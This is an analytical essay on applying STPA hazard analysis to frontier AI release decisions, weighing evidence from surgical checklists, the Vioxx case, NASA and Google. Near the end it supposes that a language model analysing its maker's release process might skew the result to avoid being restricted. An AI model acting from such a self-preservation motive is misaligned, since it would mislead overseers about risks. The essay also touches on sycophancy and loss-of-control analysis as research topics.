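P2 shows how an analyst might find a missing threshold. It forbids opening access to a model that encourages delusions or harmful impulses, but almost any chatbot will do this occasionally. Someone has to decide what rate is unacceptable, and the four thresholds in Anthropic's policy do not cover that rate.

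Mylius presents these links as ideas that need investigation. He recommends a trial in which one or two people apply STPA to a single threat, compare the results with what the company's current methods find, and record how long it took. The comparison would be fair if the people running the current methods did not see the STPA results first.

### How the list grows

With six release actions and four types, the catalogue has

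6 × 4 = 24

cells to fill. This sounds manageable, but each cell can contain many entries because the context can vary. Suppose that the analyst considers five yes-or-no conditions: whether the model is above a threshold, whether testers have attacked its safeguards, whether the incident team can restrict it in time, whether people depend on it, and whether attackers already have a comparable model. Each action then has

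2⁵ = 32

possible contexts. With one test for providing the action and one for withholding it in each context, the total is

6 × 32 × 2 = 384

tests, before any questions about timing or duration. Each further yes-or-no condition doubles the number, and with ten conditions there would be 12,288 tests. Access levels add more. If the analyst tested four levels of outside access separately, even the five conditions would require 480 tests, because there would be 128 tests for providing R2 instead of 32.

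Fortunately, many tests have the same answer for the same reason. If opening access is unsafe whenever the model is above a threshold and its safeguards are untested, the other three conditions do not matter. One entry then covers 2³ = 8 contexts. Other ways of pruning lose more:

| Way of pruning | What it might drop |
|---|---|
| Merge contexts that have the same answer for the same reason | Little, unless a condition that seemed irrelevant turns out to matter |
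| Have software enforce the rule | Failures of that software, unless someone tests it |
| Keep only entries that lead to the worst losses | Common harms on a smaller scale, such as those in P2 |
| Rank entries by severity and likelihood | Events that have never happened |
| Check only what has changed since the last release | Small changes that are harmful in combination, as in the GPT-4o update |
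| Have a language model group the scenarios, as Carlucci and colleagues did with about 250 | Unusual scenarios that do not fit a group |

Mylius favours concentrating on the worst losses if time is short. The analyst still maps the whole control structure, but then follows up only the unsafe control actions that could lead to one of those losses. This suits frameworks that already focus on catastrophes, but it would also repeat their omissions, and one reason to use STPA is to find harms that their thresholds leave out.

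Ranking by likelihood is a familiar method in engineering. Berger, in *STPA Guide*, a manual from the Finnish research centre VTT, covers the risk priority number alongside STPA. Analysts usually calculate this number by scoring severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection from 1 to 10 and multiplying the scores. Suppose that a team gives these scores to two of the entries:

| Entry | Severity | Likelihood | Difficulty of detection | Product |
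|---|---|---|---|---|
| P3: everyone gets a model that can help make a biological weapon | 10 | 1 | 3 | 30 |
| P4: a filter blocks essential medical work | 4 | 7 | 2 | 56 |

P4 ranks higher, but if the team raises P3's likelihood from 1 to 2, P3's product becomes 60 and the order reverses. Nobody has the data to choose between a 1 and a 2 for an event that has never happened. *A System Theoretic Approach to Risk* (2021) makes a related criticism of the risk matrix, a grid of probability against severity. Hazards that people cannot quantify tend to drop out of the matrix and may not reappear until there is an accident.

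Carlucci and colleagues leave the ranking to people inside a developer, who can see its past incidents, the volume of alerts and how much work its reviewers get through. They would have good data on frequent problems such as overblocking but very little on catastrophes, so it is safer to merge and automate entries first and rank only what remains. Entries left off the checklist should stay in the catalogue with the reason, so that someone can reconsider them after an incident.

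### Why twelve answers of "yes" are not enough

STPA doesn't estimate the probability of a loss or define an acceptable level of risk. So a checklist derived from it can give a committee good reasons to stop a release, but can't show that the release is acceptable.

Question 2 is a good example. Suppose that testers try 300 times to get past a filter and fail every time. If each attempt had a 1% chance of success, the probability of 300 failures in a row would be

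0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

so the testers can be fairly confident that the success rate is below about 1%. They can't be confident that it is below 0.1%. With thousands of determined attackers, even 0.1% could be too high. The calculation also assumes that real attackers are no more skilful than the testers and that each attempt is independent. Someone has to decide how many attempts are enough, and nothing in the four types can tell them.

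Mylius answers the complaint that STPA is subjective by noting that data on frontier AI risks are sparse and the possible harm is severe. Expert judgement may then be more appropriate than numerical estimates, which can be unreliable for unprecedented events. This is a good argument against inventing probabilities, but the committee must still decide how much risk to accept. Thresholds are part of the answer, and the company must also decide how strong the evidence for its safeguards has to be.

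### Box-ticking and the evidence from surgery

People can also complete a checklist without achieving its purpose. Mylius cites the 2009 Nimrod Review, which drew lessons about safety cases from the loss of a Royal Air Force aircraft in Afghanistan. He takes from it the advice to keep an STPA "action-focused", with results that feed directly into the company's safety case and framework. The advice is sensible, but he does not test whether it prevents box-ticking.

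The evidence from surgery is much better. Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009), in *A surgical safety checklist to reduce morbidity and mortality*, studied a 19-item World Health Organization checklist in eight hospitals, in cities from Seattle to Ifakara in Tanzania. They compared 3,733 patients treated before the hospitals introduced the checklist with 3,955 treated afterwards. The death rate fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and the complication rate from 11.0% to 7.0%. Neither fall is likely to be due to chance, but other changes at the hospitals over the same period could explain part of the improvement.

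Ontario then tried checklists on a much larger scale. From July 2010, the province required its hospitals to report publicly how often they used one, and Healthy Debate (2015) puts the compliance they reported at 92% to 100%. Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014), in *Introduction of surgical safety checklists in Ontario, Canada*, compared the three months before and after 101 hospitals adopted a checklist:

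| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Procedures | 109,341 | 106,370 |
| Adjusted risk of death | 0.71% | 0.65% |
| Adjusted risk of complications | 3.86% | 3.82% |

Neither difference was statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval for deaths ran from a 20% reduction in the odds to a 3% increase. That range is consistent with a worthwhile benefit, since the measured difference would amount to about 60 fewer deaths among the later patients, but not with anything like the near-halving in the eight hospitals.

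One possible explanation is that hospitals ticked the boxes without doing the checks. Leape, of the Harvard School of Public Health, doubted that hospitals had used the checklist as often as they claimed, according to The Hospitalist's *Self-reported '100%' compliance unlikely*. *Is WHO's surgical safety checklist being hyped?* (Urbach, Dimick and colleagues, 2019) is a debate on the matter between researchers from the two studies. In it, Alex Haynes and Atul Gawande argued that three months was too short and that the Ontario data included many minor operations. They added that England had made the checklist mandatory early on without helping hospitals to introduce it, and that as a result the paperwork was excellent but hospitals used the checklist inconsistently. In Scotland, where hospitals had careful support, deaths after surgery fell by 39%.

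David Urbach and Justin Dimick replied that the most impressive results came from selected groups. When South Carolina introduced checklists, deaths fell in the hospitals that completed a full safety programme but not across the state as a whole. Those hospitals may have been better at improving anyway. The only published randomised trial they knew of, which covered two hospitals, found fewer complications but no significant reduction in deaths. Critics questioned the complications result because the researchers had excluded patients whose teams did not comply.

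Reviews have not settled whether surgical checklists reduce harm after surgery. *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved* covers 25 studies. In one of them, with 6,935 patients, infections after bowel surgery fell from 24.1% to 11.5%, while the death rate stayed about the same. *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes* covers 13 studies, none of them a randomised trial.

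Both sides of the debate agree that checklists can improve how a surgical team works together. This suggests that the owners of the release questions should meet and answer them aloud, with the evidence in front of everyone, instead of each sending in a form. Training probably matters too, and Haynes and Gawande accept that some people will see its effect as inseparable from the checklist's. A law that only required developers to declare a checklist complete would resemble the policies in Ontario and England, where the benefits are hardest to find.

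A release checklist might achieve more than the surgical one. According to Urbach and Dimick, modern hospitals already required most of the steps on the surgical checklist, so it mainly reminded people of things they knew. A release checklist could reveal a gap that nobody had noticed, such as a missing test for sycophancy. But its effect would be much harder to measure. Ontario's hospitals performed more than 200,000 operations in the six months of the study, whereas a developer may release a dozen models in a year and hope never to see the worst outcome. The developer could test the checklist more directly by occasionally planting a mistake, such as a test report for the wrong version of a model, and seeing whether anyone answers "no".

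## How well STPA works: evidence from medicine, aviation, software and AI

No AI developer has published a trial of STPA on a real model release, so the evidence comes from other kinds of decisions. The closest is whether to approve or withdraw a drug. Drug companies and regulators also have to judge whether a product is safe enough to sell and when to take it back, and some dangers become clear only after millions of people have used it.

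### The approval and withdrawal of Vioxx

*Engineering a Safer World* (Leveson, 2011) describes an analysis of the painkiller Vioxx by Matthieu Couturier, one of Leveson's students at MIT. Leveson explains that drugs differ from most systems engineers deal with. A missile is usually safe if nobody launches it, so engineers can concentrate on preventing the launch, but a patient may die of the disease if a doctor withholds a drug. Leveson calls this a "risk/risk situation". An AI developer is in the same position if hospitals need its model to defend their computers.

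The analysis starts from two losses: a treatment damages patients' health, or patients do not get a treatment they need. Three hazards lead to them:

- An unsafe drug reaches the public, for example because its label is wrong or because nobody withdraws it after evidence of harm.
- Patients take drugs unsafely, for example in a dangerous combination.
- Patients do not get an effective treatment they require, for example because regulators reject it, its maker withdraws it or development takes unnecessarily long.

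The last hazard corresponds to H5 but is broader. It covers even patients who cannot afford the drug, which makes sense in a public health analysis.

The main controller is the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Its Office of New Drugs approves drugs, sets their labels and can order them off the market. Its Office of Surveillance and Epidemiology studies reports of harm and can recommend a withdrawal, but cannot order one. Leveson's map also includes Congress, advisory boards, researchers, medical journals, insurers, drug companies, doctors and patients.

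| When | What happened |
|---|---|
| January 1999 | Merck, the maker of Vioxx, starts a trial comparing it with naproxen, an older painkiller |
| May 1999 | The FDA approves Vioxx, with a warning about possible digestive problems |
| March 2000 | Merck announces that Vioxx was easier on the digestive tract than naproxen but doubled the risk of cardiovascular problems |
| April 2000 | The FDA recommends an animal study of the cardiovascular risk, which nobody carries out |
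| September 2001 | The FDA tells Merck to stop misleading doctors about this risk |
| April 2002 | The FDA requires the label to mention a possible link to heart attacks and strokes |
| September 2004 | Merck withdraws Vioxx |

Merck argued that naproxen had protected the heart and that Vioxx had not harmed it. A trial against a placebo could have tested this claim, but the FDA never ordered one. The evidence eventually came from a study Merck had started in 2001 to show that Vioxx also worked against growths in the bowel. The study ended early because patients on Vioxx were having more heart attacks and strokes than those on a placebo. David Graham, a scientist at the FDA, linked the drug to more than 27,000 heart attacks or deaths.

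Couturier first checked whether every safety requirement had a controller responsible for it and found no obvious gaps. Some requirements had several controllers. For example, the FDA, the drug companies and doctors were all supposed to watch for side effects. Yet Vioxx stayed on sale for four and a half years after Merck announced the doubled risk. A developer that names someone responsible for every release action has therefore fixed only the most visible problem.

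Couturier then looked at the pressures on each controller. Vioxx brought in $2.5 billion in 2003, 11% of Merck's revenue. Only the FDA office that had approved the drug could order a recall, which would have hurt that office's reputation. By 2004, companies' fees also paid for more than half of the FDA's drug centre. The feedback was poor too. Merck's published trial results included only 17 of the 20 heart attacks among patients on Vioxx. The company said the other three had happened after the trial ended, and it told the FDA about them in October 2000.

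Delay made these pressures worse. Couturier modelled prescriptions as two loops. In one, sales pay for advertising, which leads to more sales. In the other, side effects make doctors more cautious, which reduces sales. The second loop should limit the first, but it takes effect only after people notice the side effects. With Vioxx, doctors had written millions of prescriptions by then. A popular AI model can gain users much faster than a drug can, which leaves less time to collect reports of harm before many people are using it.

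He also used his models to examine the reforms that followed, and concluded that most of the changes Congress made in 2007 would help, that a few might do harm, and that the law left out other needed changes because it concentrated on the FDA. His own recommendations covered nearly every controller on the map. His assessment of the reforms is the most distinctive result of the analysis, but it is a prediction from a model, and Leveson reports no later test of it.

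Another limitation is that Couturier knew the outcome and combined STPA with an accident analysis and a computer simulation, so nobody can tell what STPA alone would have found in 1999. A catalogue written that year could easily have included "the FDA leaves a drug on sale when it causes heart attacks", but the FDA could not have learned from it that Vioxx caused them. The useful rule would have covered disputed evidence, for example by giving Merck a deadline to rule out the dangerous explanation or accept restrictions. Question 4 on the sample checklist covers such evidence before a launch by requiring someone to find the reason for every concern that testers raise. The Vioxx case suggests that developers need the same question after launch.

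### An approval authority at NASA

NASA's reorganisation after the loss of the space shuttle *Columbia* is a closer parallel to a release committee. The agency moved technical decisions about safety from programme managers to an Independent Technical Authority under its chief engineer. He delegated some of his powers to specialists called warrant holders, who could approve exceptions to the technical requirements.

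Leveson and others at MIT used the four types to look for ways this arrangement could go wrong. They adapted the types to decisions:

1. The authority approves something unsafe.
2. It rejects something safe.
3. It takes too long to decide.
4. It decides well, but the decision has too little effect on what engineers build or operate.

The last item replaces the usual question about duration. A good decision with no effect is strictly a loss scenario, but whether a decision had any effect is an obvious thing to ask about a committee. The MIT group also saw that slow reviews could lead engineers to bypass required approval. A release committee could have this problem if a long checklist applied to new models but not to updates, because product teams would have a reason to label new models as updates.

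NASA had already analysed the same reorganisation through interviews and meetings with risk experts, and had identified about 100 risks. The MIT group, without seeing those results, identified about 250, including all of NASA's. It found more partly because it included more controllers, such as Congress and the White House. Leveson concedes that nobody can tell whether NASA missed the other risks or considered and discarded them.

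The group had to shorten its list of risks, and sorted them by when someone should deal with them. Staff support for the new authority needed checking immediately, because the authority could not survive without it. Checking whether NASA could find good successors to the first warrant holders could wait. Routine inspections could deal with many of the other risks. A developer could sort its catalogue the same way without guessing any probabilities.

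### Comparisons with older methods

Leveson wrote in 2011 that few formal comparisons existed, and she or her colleagues had taken part in several of those she described. One concerned the HTV, the Japanese cargo craft whose abort command appears in the handbook. Engineers had already examined it with fault trees, which work backwards from an accident to the combinations of failures that could cause it. Engineers from MIT and the Japanese space agency then applied STPA. They found every cause the fault trees had identified, and others involving software and human error.

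An STPA of the US missile defence system also found ways to launch an interceptor by mistake that earlier analyses had not identified. Some involved no failed component. Each part had its own safety programme, but connecting the parts had created new problems. These two cases are the best evidence that STPA helps analysts find dangerous interactions. However, people who had developed or taught the method took part in the spacecraft study, and the missile analysis was not a controlled comparison.

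Other researchers have since made comparisons, and *A novel STPA approach to software safety and security*, a paper on autonomous ships, summarises several of them. The table below combines its summaries with Leveson's cases. Bowtie analysis uses a diagram with an event's causes on one side and its consequences on the other. HAZOP uses guide words such as "more than" to find deviations in a process. FMEA (failure mode and effects analysis) starts from the ways each component could fail.

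| System | Other methods | Result |
|---|---|---|
| NASA's technical authority | Interviews and expert meetings | About 250 risks with STPA, about 100 without |
| Cargo spacecraft | Fault trees | STPA led to all the same causes and some new ones |
| Autonomous ships (two studies) | Various | STPA could cover the most important hazards |
| Mobile robots | Bowtie analysis | STPA did better, but the researchers recommended using both |
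| Automatic braking in cars | HAZOP, FMEA and FRAM | Every method had advantages and disadvantages |

The braking study's result is modest, but it matters because Leveson designed STPA for software-heavy systems like automatic braking. If each method still had advantages there, a developer has little reason to give up the methods it already uses. Another paper cited in the same review recommended combining STPA with FMEA for ships.

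Medical physicists also use STPA. *Systematic review of prospective hazard analysis in radiation therapy* includes six studies that used it and eleven that used fault trees. These figures show that hospital specialists find STPA usable, but not whether patients had fewer accidents.

Most of these comparisons share the weakness that they only count or describe what each method finds. A method that prompts analysts with more questions will usually produce more answers, but a longer list is better only if the extra entries are real dangers. Researchers need a standard to check the lists against to find out whether they are.

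### Whether repeated analyses agree

Hulme, Stanton and colleagues (2022), in *Testing the reliability and validity of risk assessment methods in Human Factors*, tested STPA and two related methods. They checked whether a person who repeated an analysis got the same results, and whether people's results matched an external reference. People using STPA identified the most risks, but the method's reliability and validity were only weak to moderate. The differences between the three methods were not statistically significant.

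The researchers scored the results with signal detection theory, which sorts every possible answer into four groups. A hit is a risk on both the analyst's list and the reference list. A miss is on the reference list alone, and a false alarm is on the analyst's list alone. A correct rejection is on neither. With *a* hits, *b* false alarms, *c* misses and *d* correct rejections, one common measure of agreement is

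φ = (*ad* − *bc*) / √((*a* + *b*)(*c* + *d*)(*a* + *c*)(*b* + *d*))

It is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 if the analyst is guessing. Suppose that experts have examined 100 possible entries for a release catalogue and judged 40 of them to be real dangers. An analyst also picks 40, but the lists differ:

| | On the experts' list | Not on the experts' list |
|---|---|---|
| On the analyst's list | 26 | 14 |
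| Not on the analyst's list | 14 | 46 |

The analyst and the experts agree on 72 of the 100 entries, which sounds respectable. The measure is

φ = (26 × 46 − 14 × 14) / √(40 × 60 × 40 × 60) ≈ 0.42

which most people would call moderate. The analyst has nevertheless missed 14 of the 40 dangers, or 35%. To raise the measure to about 0.8 with a list of the same length, the analyst could miss only five. These numbers are invented, but they show why "moderate" agreement is worrying in a safety analysis.

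The 2022 study does not establish how well different analysts agree. The closest evidence concerns CAST, a related method for explaining accidents. In *Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods* (2023), 30 people analysed the 2018 collision in Arizona in which an automated Uber test car killed a pedestrian. They used CAST and two other methods, and repeated the work four weeks later. The researchers compared ten of the participants with each other. Agreement was weak to moderate for all three methods, although agreement between different people was significantly higher with CAST than with the others.

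Participants in that study only had to sort contributory factors that the researchers gave them. For CAST, they sorted 17 factors into its scheme of control and feedback problems. Someone doing an STPA has to find the dangers first, which leaves more room for disagreement. On the other hand, the participants needed no previous experience with the methods. They had brief training and a half-hour practice for each one, then worked alone for an hour under exam conditions. A trained team that spends weeks on its own system might be far more consistent.

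The same article describes an earlier comparison of four independent analyses of the *Sewol* ferry disaster in South Korea. The analysts' lists of causes overlapped by 65% when they used CAST and by 38% when they used AcciMap, which arranges causes by level from equipment up to government. Overlap between the two methods' results was as low as 8%. People using one method can therefore agree fairly well with each other and still reach a very different account from people using another.

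### What low agreement means for a binding checklist

Suppose a law required developers to carry out an STPA before each release and follow the resulting checklist. If analysts agreed as little as they did in these studies, the contents of the checklist would depend on who did the analysis. A company acting in good faith could hire a competent analyst and still get a list that left out the question that mattered. A company could also hire three analysts and use the most convenient list. A regulator who repeated the analysis would find differences in either case, so a difference alone would not prove cheating.

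The rule would be easier to enforce if it applied to a particular list of questions instead of the method. A developer could publish its list, give reasons for any questions it later removed, and let outsiders propose new ones. It should also start from the previous list each time, because the 2022 study suggests that even the same analyst may drop questions when starting over.

People may agree on the checklist's answers even if they agree little about which entries belong in a catalogue. Two inspectors who send the same test requests through the same routes should get the same result for question 10, but they might well disagree about question 7, whether blocked users have an adequate substitute. Checklist writers can make the answers more reliable by asking for a log or a timed drill wherever possible.

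Combining several analysts' lists should help fill in missing entries. Dallat and Salmon, in *Testing the validity of the Networked Hazard Analysis and Risk Management System*, studied Net-HARMS, one of the two methods that Hulme and colleagues compared with STPA. Individual analysts did poorly, but pooling their analyses significantly improved the results. Experts who reviewed the false alarms thought some might be credible risks, so the reference list may have been incomplete.

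The 2023 article on accident analysis takes a less favourable view, that combining unreliable analyses adds false alarms along with hits. The example above can show how large both effects might be. If three analysts work independently and each misses 35% of the real dangers, the share that all three miss is

0.35³ ≈ 0.04

or about two of the 40. Each analyst also wrongly picks 14 of the 60 harmless entries. The number that at least one of them picks is

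60 × (1 − (46/60)³) ≈ 33

The combined list has about 71 entries, of which 38 are real and 33 are not. In practice, analysts with similar training would tend to miss the same things, so the gain would be smaller.

Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on what the list is for. Combining the lists makes sense for a catalogue, because a false entry takes an engineer some time to check, while a missing one may lead to a disaster. On a launch checklist, 33 pointless questions could delay useful releases and teach people to answer without thinking. A developer should therefore pool the analyses, then have specialists remove the false entries before writing the checklist.

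### Google's use of STPA on software

Google first used STPA in 2020 and has the most detailed public record of using it among companies that develop frontier models. Its site reliability engineers, who keep services such as Google Maps running, did the work. *The Evolution of SRE at Google* (Falzone and Sloss, 2024), published by the computing association USENIX, explains the method using an outage from 2021.

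Google had a program that reduced the computing resources reserved for any service that was not using its full share. The program received a usage figure that was far too low for a critical service, so it calculated a new share well below what the service needed. The system held the change for several weeks so that someone could intervene, but it notified nobody. The program then made the cut and caused a major outage. In STPA's terms, faulty feedback led the program to provide a command in a context where it was unsafe.

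A waiting period protects people only if somebody knows that it has started and what to look for. Question 8 on the sample checklist therefore covers outside experts' comments on the safety report as well as its publication date.

Falzone and Sloss write that Google has analysed some of its most complex systems, with "engineer-weeks of work per analysis", and found hundreds of scenarios that could lead to problems. Engineers fixed these before they caused an outage. In *Mapping a Better Future with STPA*, Klein (2025) says his team at Google has "prevented major incidents". Neither source gives the number of outages before and after Google adopted STPA, or compares teams that used it with teams that did not.

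The claim rests mainly on design flaws that engineers can describe. Theo Klein gives the clearest example in Google's podcast episode *The One with STPA, Jeffrey Snover, and Theo Klein*. A planned program for Google Maps would read a file of road closures, compare it with the previous file, and add any new closures to the map. If a street closed for a parade and the program failed to add the closure, the next file would still list it, so the program would find no difference and never retry. Drivers would keep getting directions through the parade. The program would have worked as designed, and colleagues had already approved the design.

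The team found three flaws in its first 90 minutes and seven in total. Klein estimates that five engineers spent a combined 27 hours or so on the work, including the fixes, which took little effort because nobody had written the program yet. Readers can follow the logic of the parade example and see that the flaw was real. It is less certain that the flaw would have caused an incident, since a later test or an alert driver might have revealed it first.

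Those 27 hours covered only part of an STPA. Klein estimates that the team examined 20% of the system, and says Google's engineers rarely finish an analysis because they find so much in the first fifth. Jeffrey Snover, another Google engineer, describes the MIT approach as suited to nuclear plants, where engineers have to solve everything. Google chooses what to fix by how many ways a problem could occur and how expensive the fix is. That is sensible for a map, but for a model that might help someone make a biological weapon, a single scenario in the unexamined 80% could matter more than all the others.

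Klein, Holthaus and Barroso (2025), in *STPA for Software Systems*, teach the method with a decision that closely resembles R5, whether an engineer on duty should return a service to its previous version:

| Type | Unsafe control action | Counterpart for a model |
|---|---|---|
| Not provided | The engineer does not roll back when the service is returning errors | Leaders leave a harmful update in place (N4) |
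| Provided | The engineer rolls back when the old version no longer works with the rest of the system | Users return to a model whose filters no longer run |
| Wrong time | The engineer rolls back too late after the errors begin | Leaders wait until many users have suffered harm |
| Wrong duration | The engineer keeps rolling back after the old version also starts to return errors | Staff keep moving users to a model that is causing harm too |

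The second row adds a danger missing from the twenty sample entries for the imagined developer. A developer could avoid it by testing the old model with the current filters during the rehearsal in question 6.

Klein and colleagues' scenarios for why a rollback might not happen would also fit an AI developer. In one, two teams share the duty and each expects the other to respond. In another, the engineer on duty lacks permission, and the system reports this only when the rollback is due to start. In a third, someone has already shut down a service that the old version needs. These are teaching examples, not findings about a model release.

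### Training and cost

Google has had more trouble spreading the method than using it. Holthaus reports in *Teaching a new way to prevent outages at Google* that registration for a three-day workshop filled within days, but only about half of the registrants came. Most attendees enjoyed it but did not then try STPA on their own systems. In an earlier course, seven participants drew control structures for seven different systems, and the instructors struggled to learn enough about each one to help. Participants found it particularly hard to decide how much detail to include.

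So to get good catalogues, a developer would need an experienced facilitator working with people who know the release process. A short course for its product managers probably would not be enough. *STPA for Program Management* (2025) gives an idea of the time involved. Two facilitators and the owner of a programme that selected training material on generative AI met for about an hour a week over four months, or about 50 person-hours in total. The presenters describe the result as accurate but not exhaustive. Analysing a release process would take longer, because a frontier model can hurt people in more ways than a programme that selects training material, but the study shows that a small team can analyse an organisation without stopping its other work.

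Nearly everything known about Google's results comes from people who teach or promote STPA there. Some also work with the method's co-developer. Thomas, Klein and Holthaus taught a workshop together in March 2026 (*STPA Hazard Analysis Practice*, 2026). The design flaws are still real, but the connection is a reason to want failures reported too, such as analyses that found nothing useful or outages in systems that engineers had already analysed.

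### Applications to AI systems

Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, applied STPA to three AI systems that differ much more from each other than successive versions of a chatbot do:

| System | How people use it | Where the information came from |
|---|---|---|
| A statistical model that predicts blood infections in premature babies | A clinician makes the final decision | A meeting with a developer and a published paper |
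| A learning program that sets insulin doses | It injects without a person approving each dose | Monthly meetings with two researchers over eight months |
| Programs that generate images for storyboards | Artists use them as tools | Eight interviews and a workshop with 15 participants |

They concluded that STPA's concepts and steps apply to AI but need adapting, because people may not understand how a model works, know everything it can do or be able to check its outputs easily. How much adapting depends on the system. An analyst can fairly easily list what the infection model produces, but an image generator could produce almost anything. A frontier model is closer to the image generator, so its catalogue will omit more contexts that nobody thought of.

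STPA is also difficult to apply to AI because people disagree about which outputs are harmful and how much harm is acceptable, whereas everyone agrees that an aircraft crash is a loss. Rismani and colleagues therefore define a loss as a violation of something stakeholders value and include social factors in the analysis. This makes the choice of stakeholders more important. A company that consults only its customers could produce a very different catalogue from one that also consults teachers or psychiatrists.

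Their guideline, PHASE, is meant to help analysts find hazards that build up from separate small issues, trace each harm to someone who can reduce it, and keep looking for new hazards after launch. All of this would be useful for release decisions, but Rismani and colleagues set out to learn how to apply STPA to AI and what it offers an analyst, not whether it prevents more harm than other methods. They also chose projects whose developers would work closely with them. An outside analyst without that access would have to guess at much of the control structure, as Carlucci and colleagues did.

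In *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) give analysts prompts about AI to help them build loss scenarios. The prompts cover each part of the control loop, from a controller's beliefs to delays in its feedback. Barrett and colleagues try them on a hypothetical intelligence agency that uses AI agents to monitor chats.

The framework is limited to a simple control system in operation. It does not yet fully cover several AI agents working together, AI systems that improve themselves, or systems in which no single controller is in charge. Frontier developers already run large numbers of agents and use AI to speed up their research, so these gaps affect R1, the approval of internal use, more than any other release action.

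Barrett and colleagues also state that their framework does not address whether more capable systems should be trained or deployed. It assumes such systems exist and helps people reason about control. They call its use for AI with general human-level ability or beyond an open question, for which "there can be no current evidential support". This limits the scope of their work but does not rule out using STPA to inform a release decision. However, anyone who cites their work in support of a release checklist would be using it for a purpose they explicitly excluded.

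### Language models as analysts

A language model could make STPA much faster, since it can fill in thousands of rows far sooner than a team could. Carlucci and colleagues arranged independent verification of the scenarios a model wrote for them. Such verification can catch wrong scenarios, but it cannot easily find the ones the model left out. To measure those omissions, researchers would have to compare the model's list with a reference list and count the misses, as Hulme and colleagues did for people.

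Running the same model ten times and pooling the lists would help less than adding nine independent analysts, because the runs would tend to miss the same things. A model that analyses its own maker's release process could also have a stake in the result if it has learned to avoid being restricted. Much of what an STPA needs is not written down. Snover says engineers usually fall silent when he asks them what a system's goal is. Klein likewise describes STPA as a "question-prompting engine" for people. A language model can supply the questions, but a developer's staff would still have to find out who is on duty at the weekend and whether that person is allowed to withdraw a model.

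### A trial that developers could run

Past incidents would allow a fairer test than most of those above. A developer could choose several releases that led to problems it never made public and several that went well, then give outside analysts only the documents that existed before each launch, without saying which releases had led to problems. One group would use STPA and another the company's current method, with the same number of hours.

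The researchers could then count how many of the real problems each group had listed, and how many of its objections would have stopped a harmless release. The test needs harmless releases because a group that objected to everything would otherwise get a perfect score. It would still provide little evidence about catastrophes that have never happened, but a developer already has the documents, and by Google's figures the analysts' time would cost very little compared with training a model.
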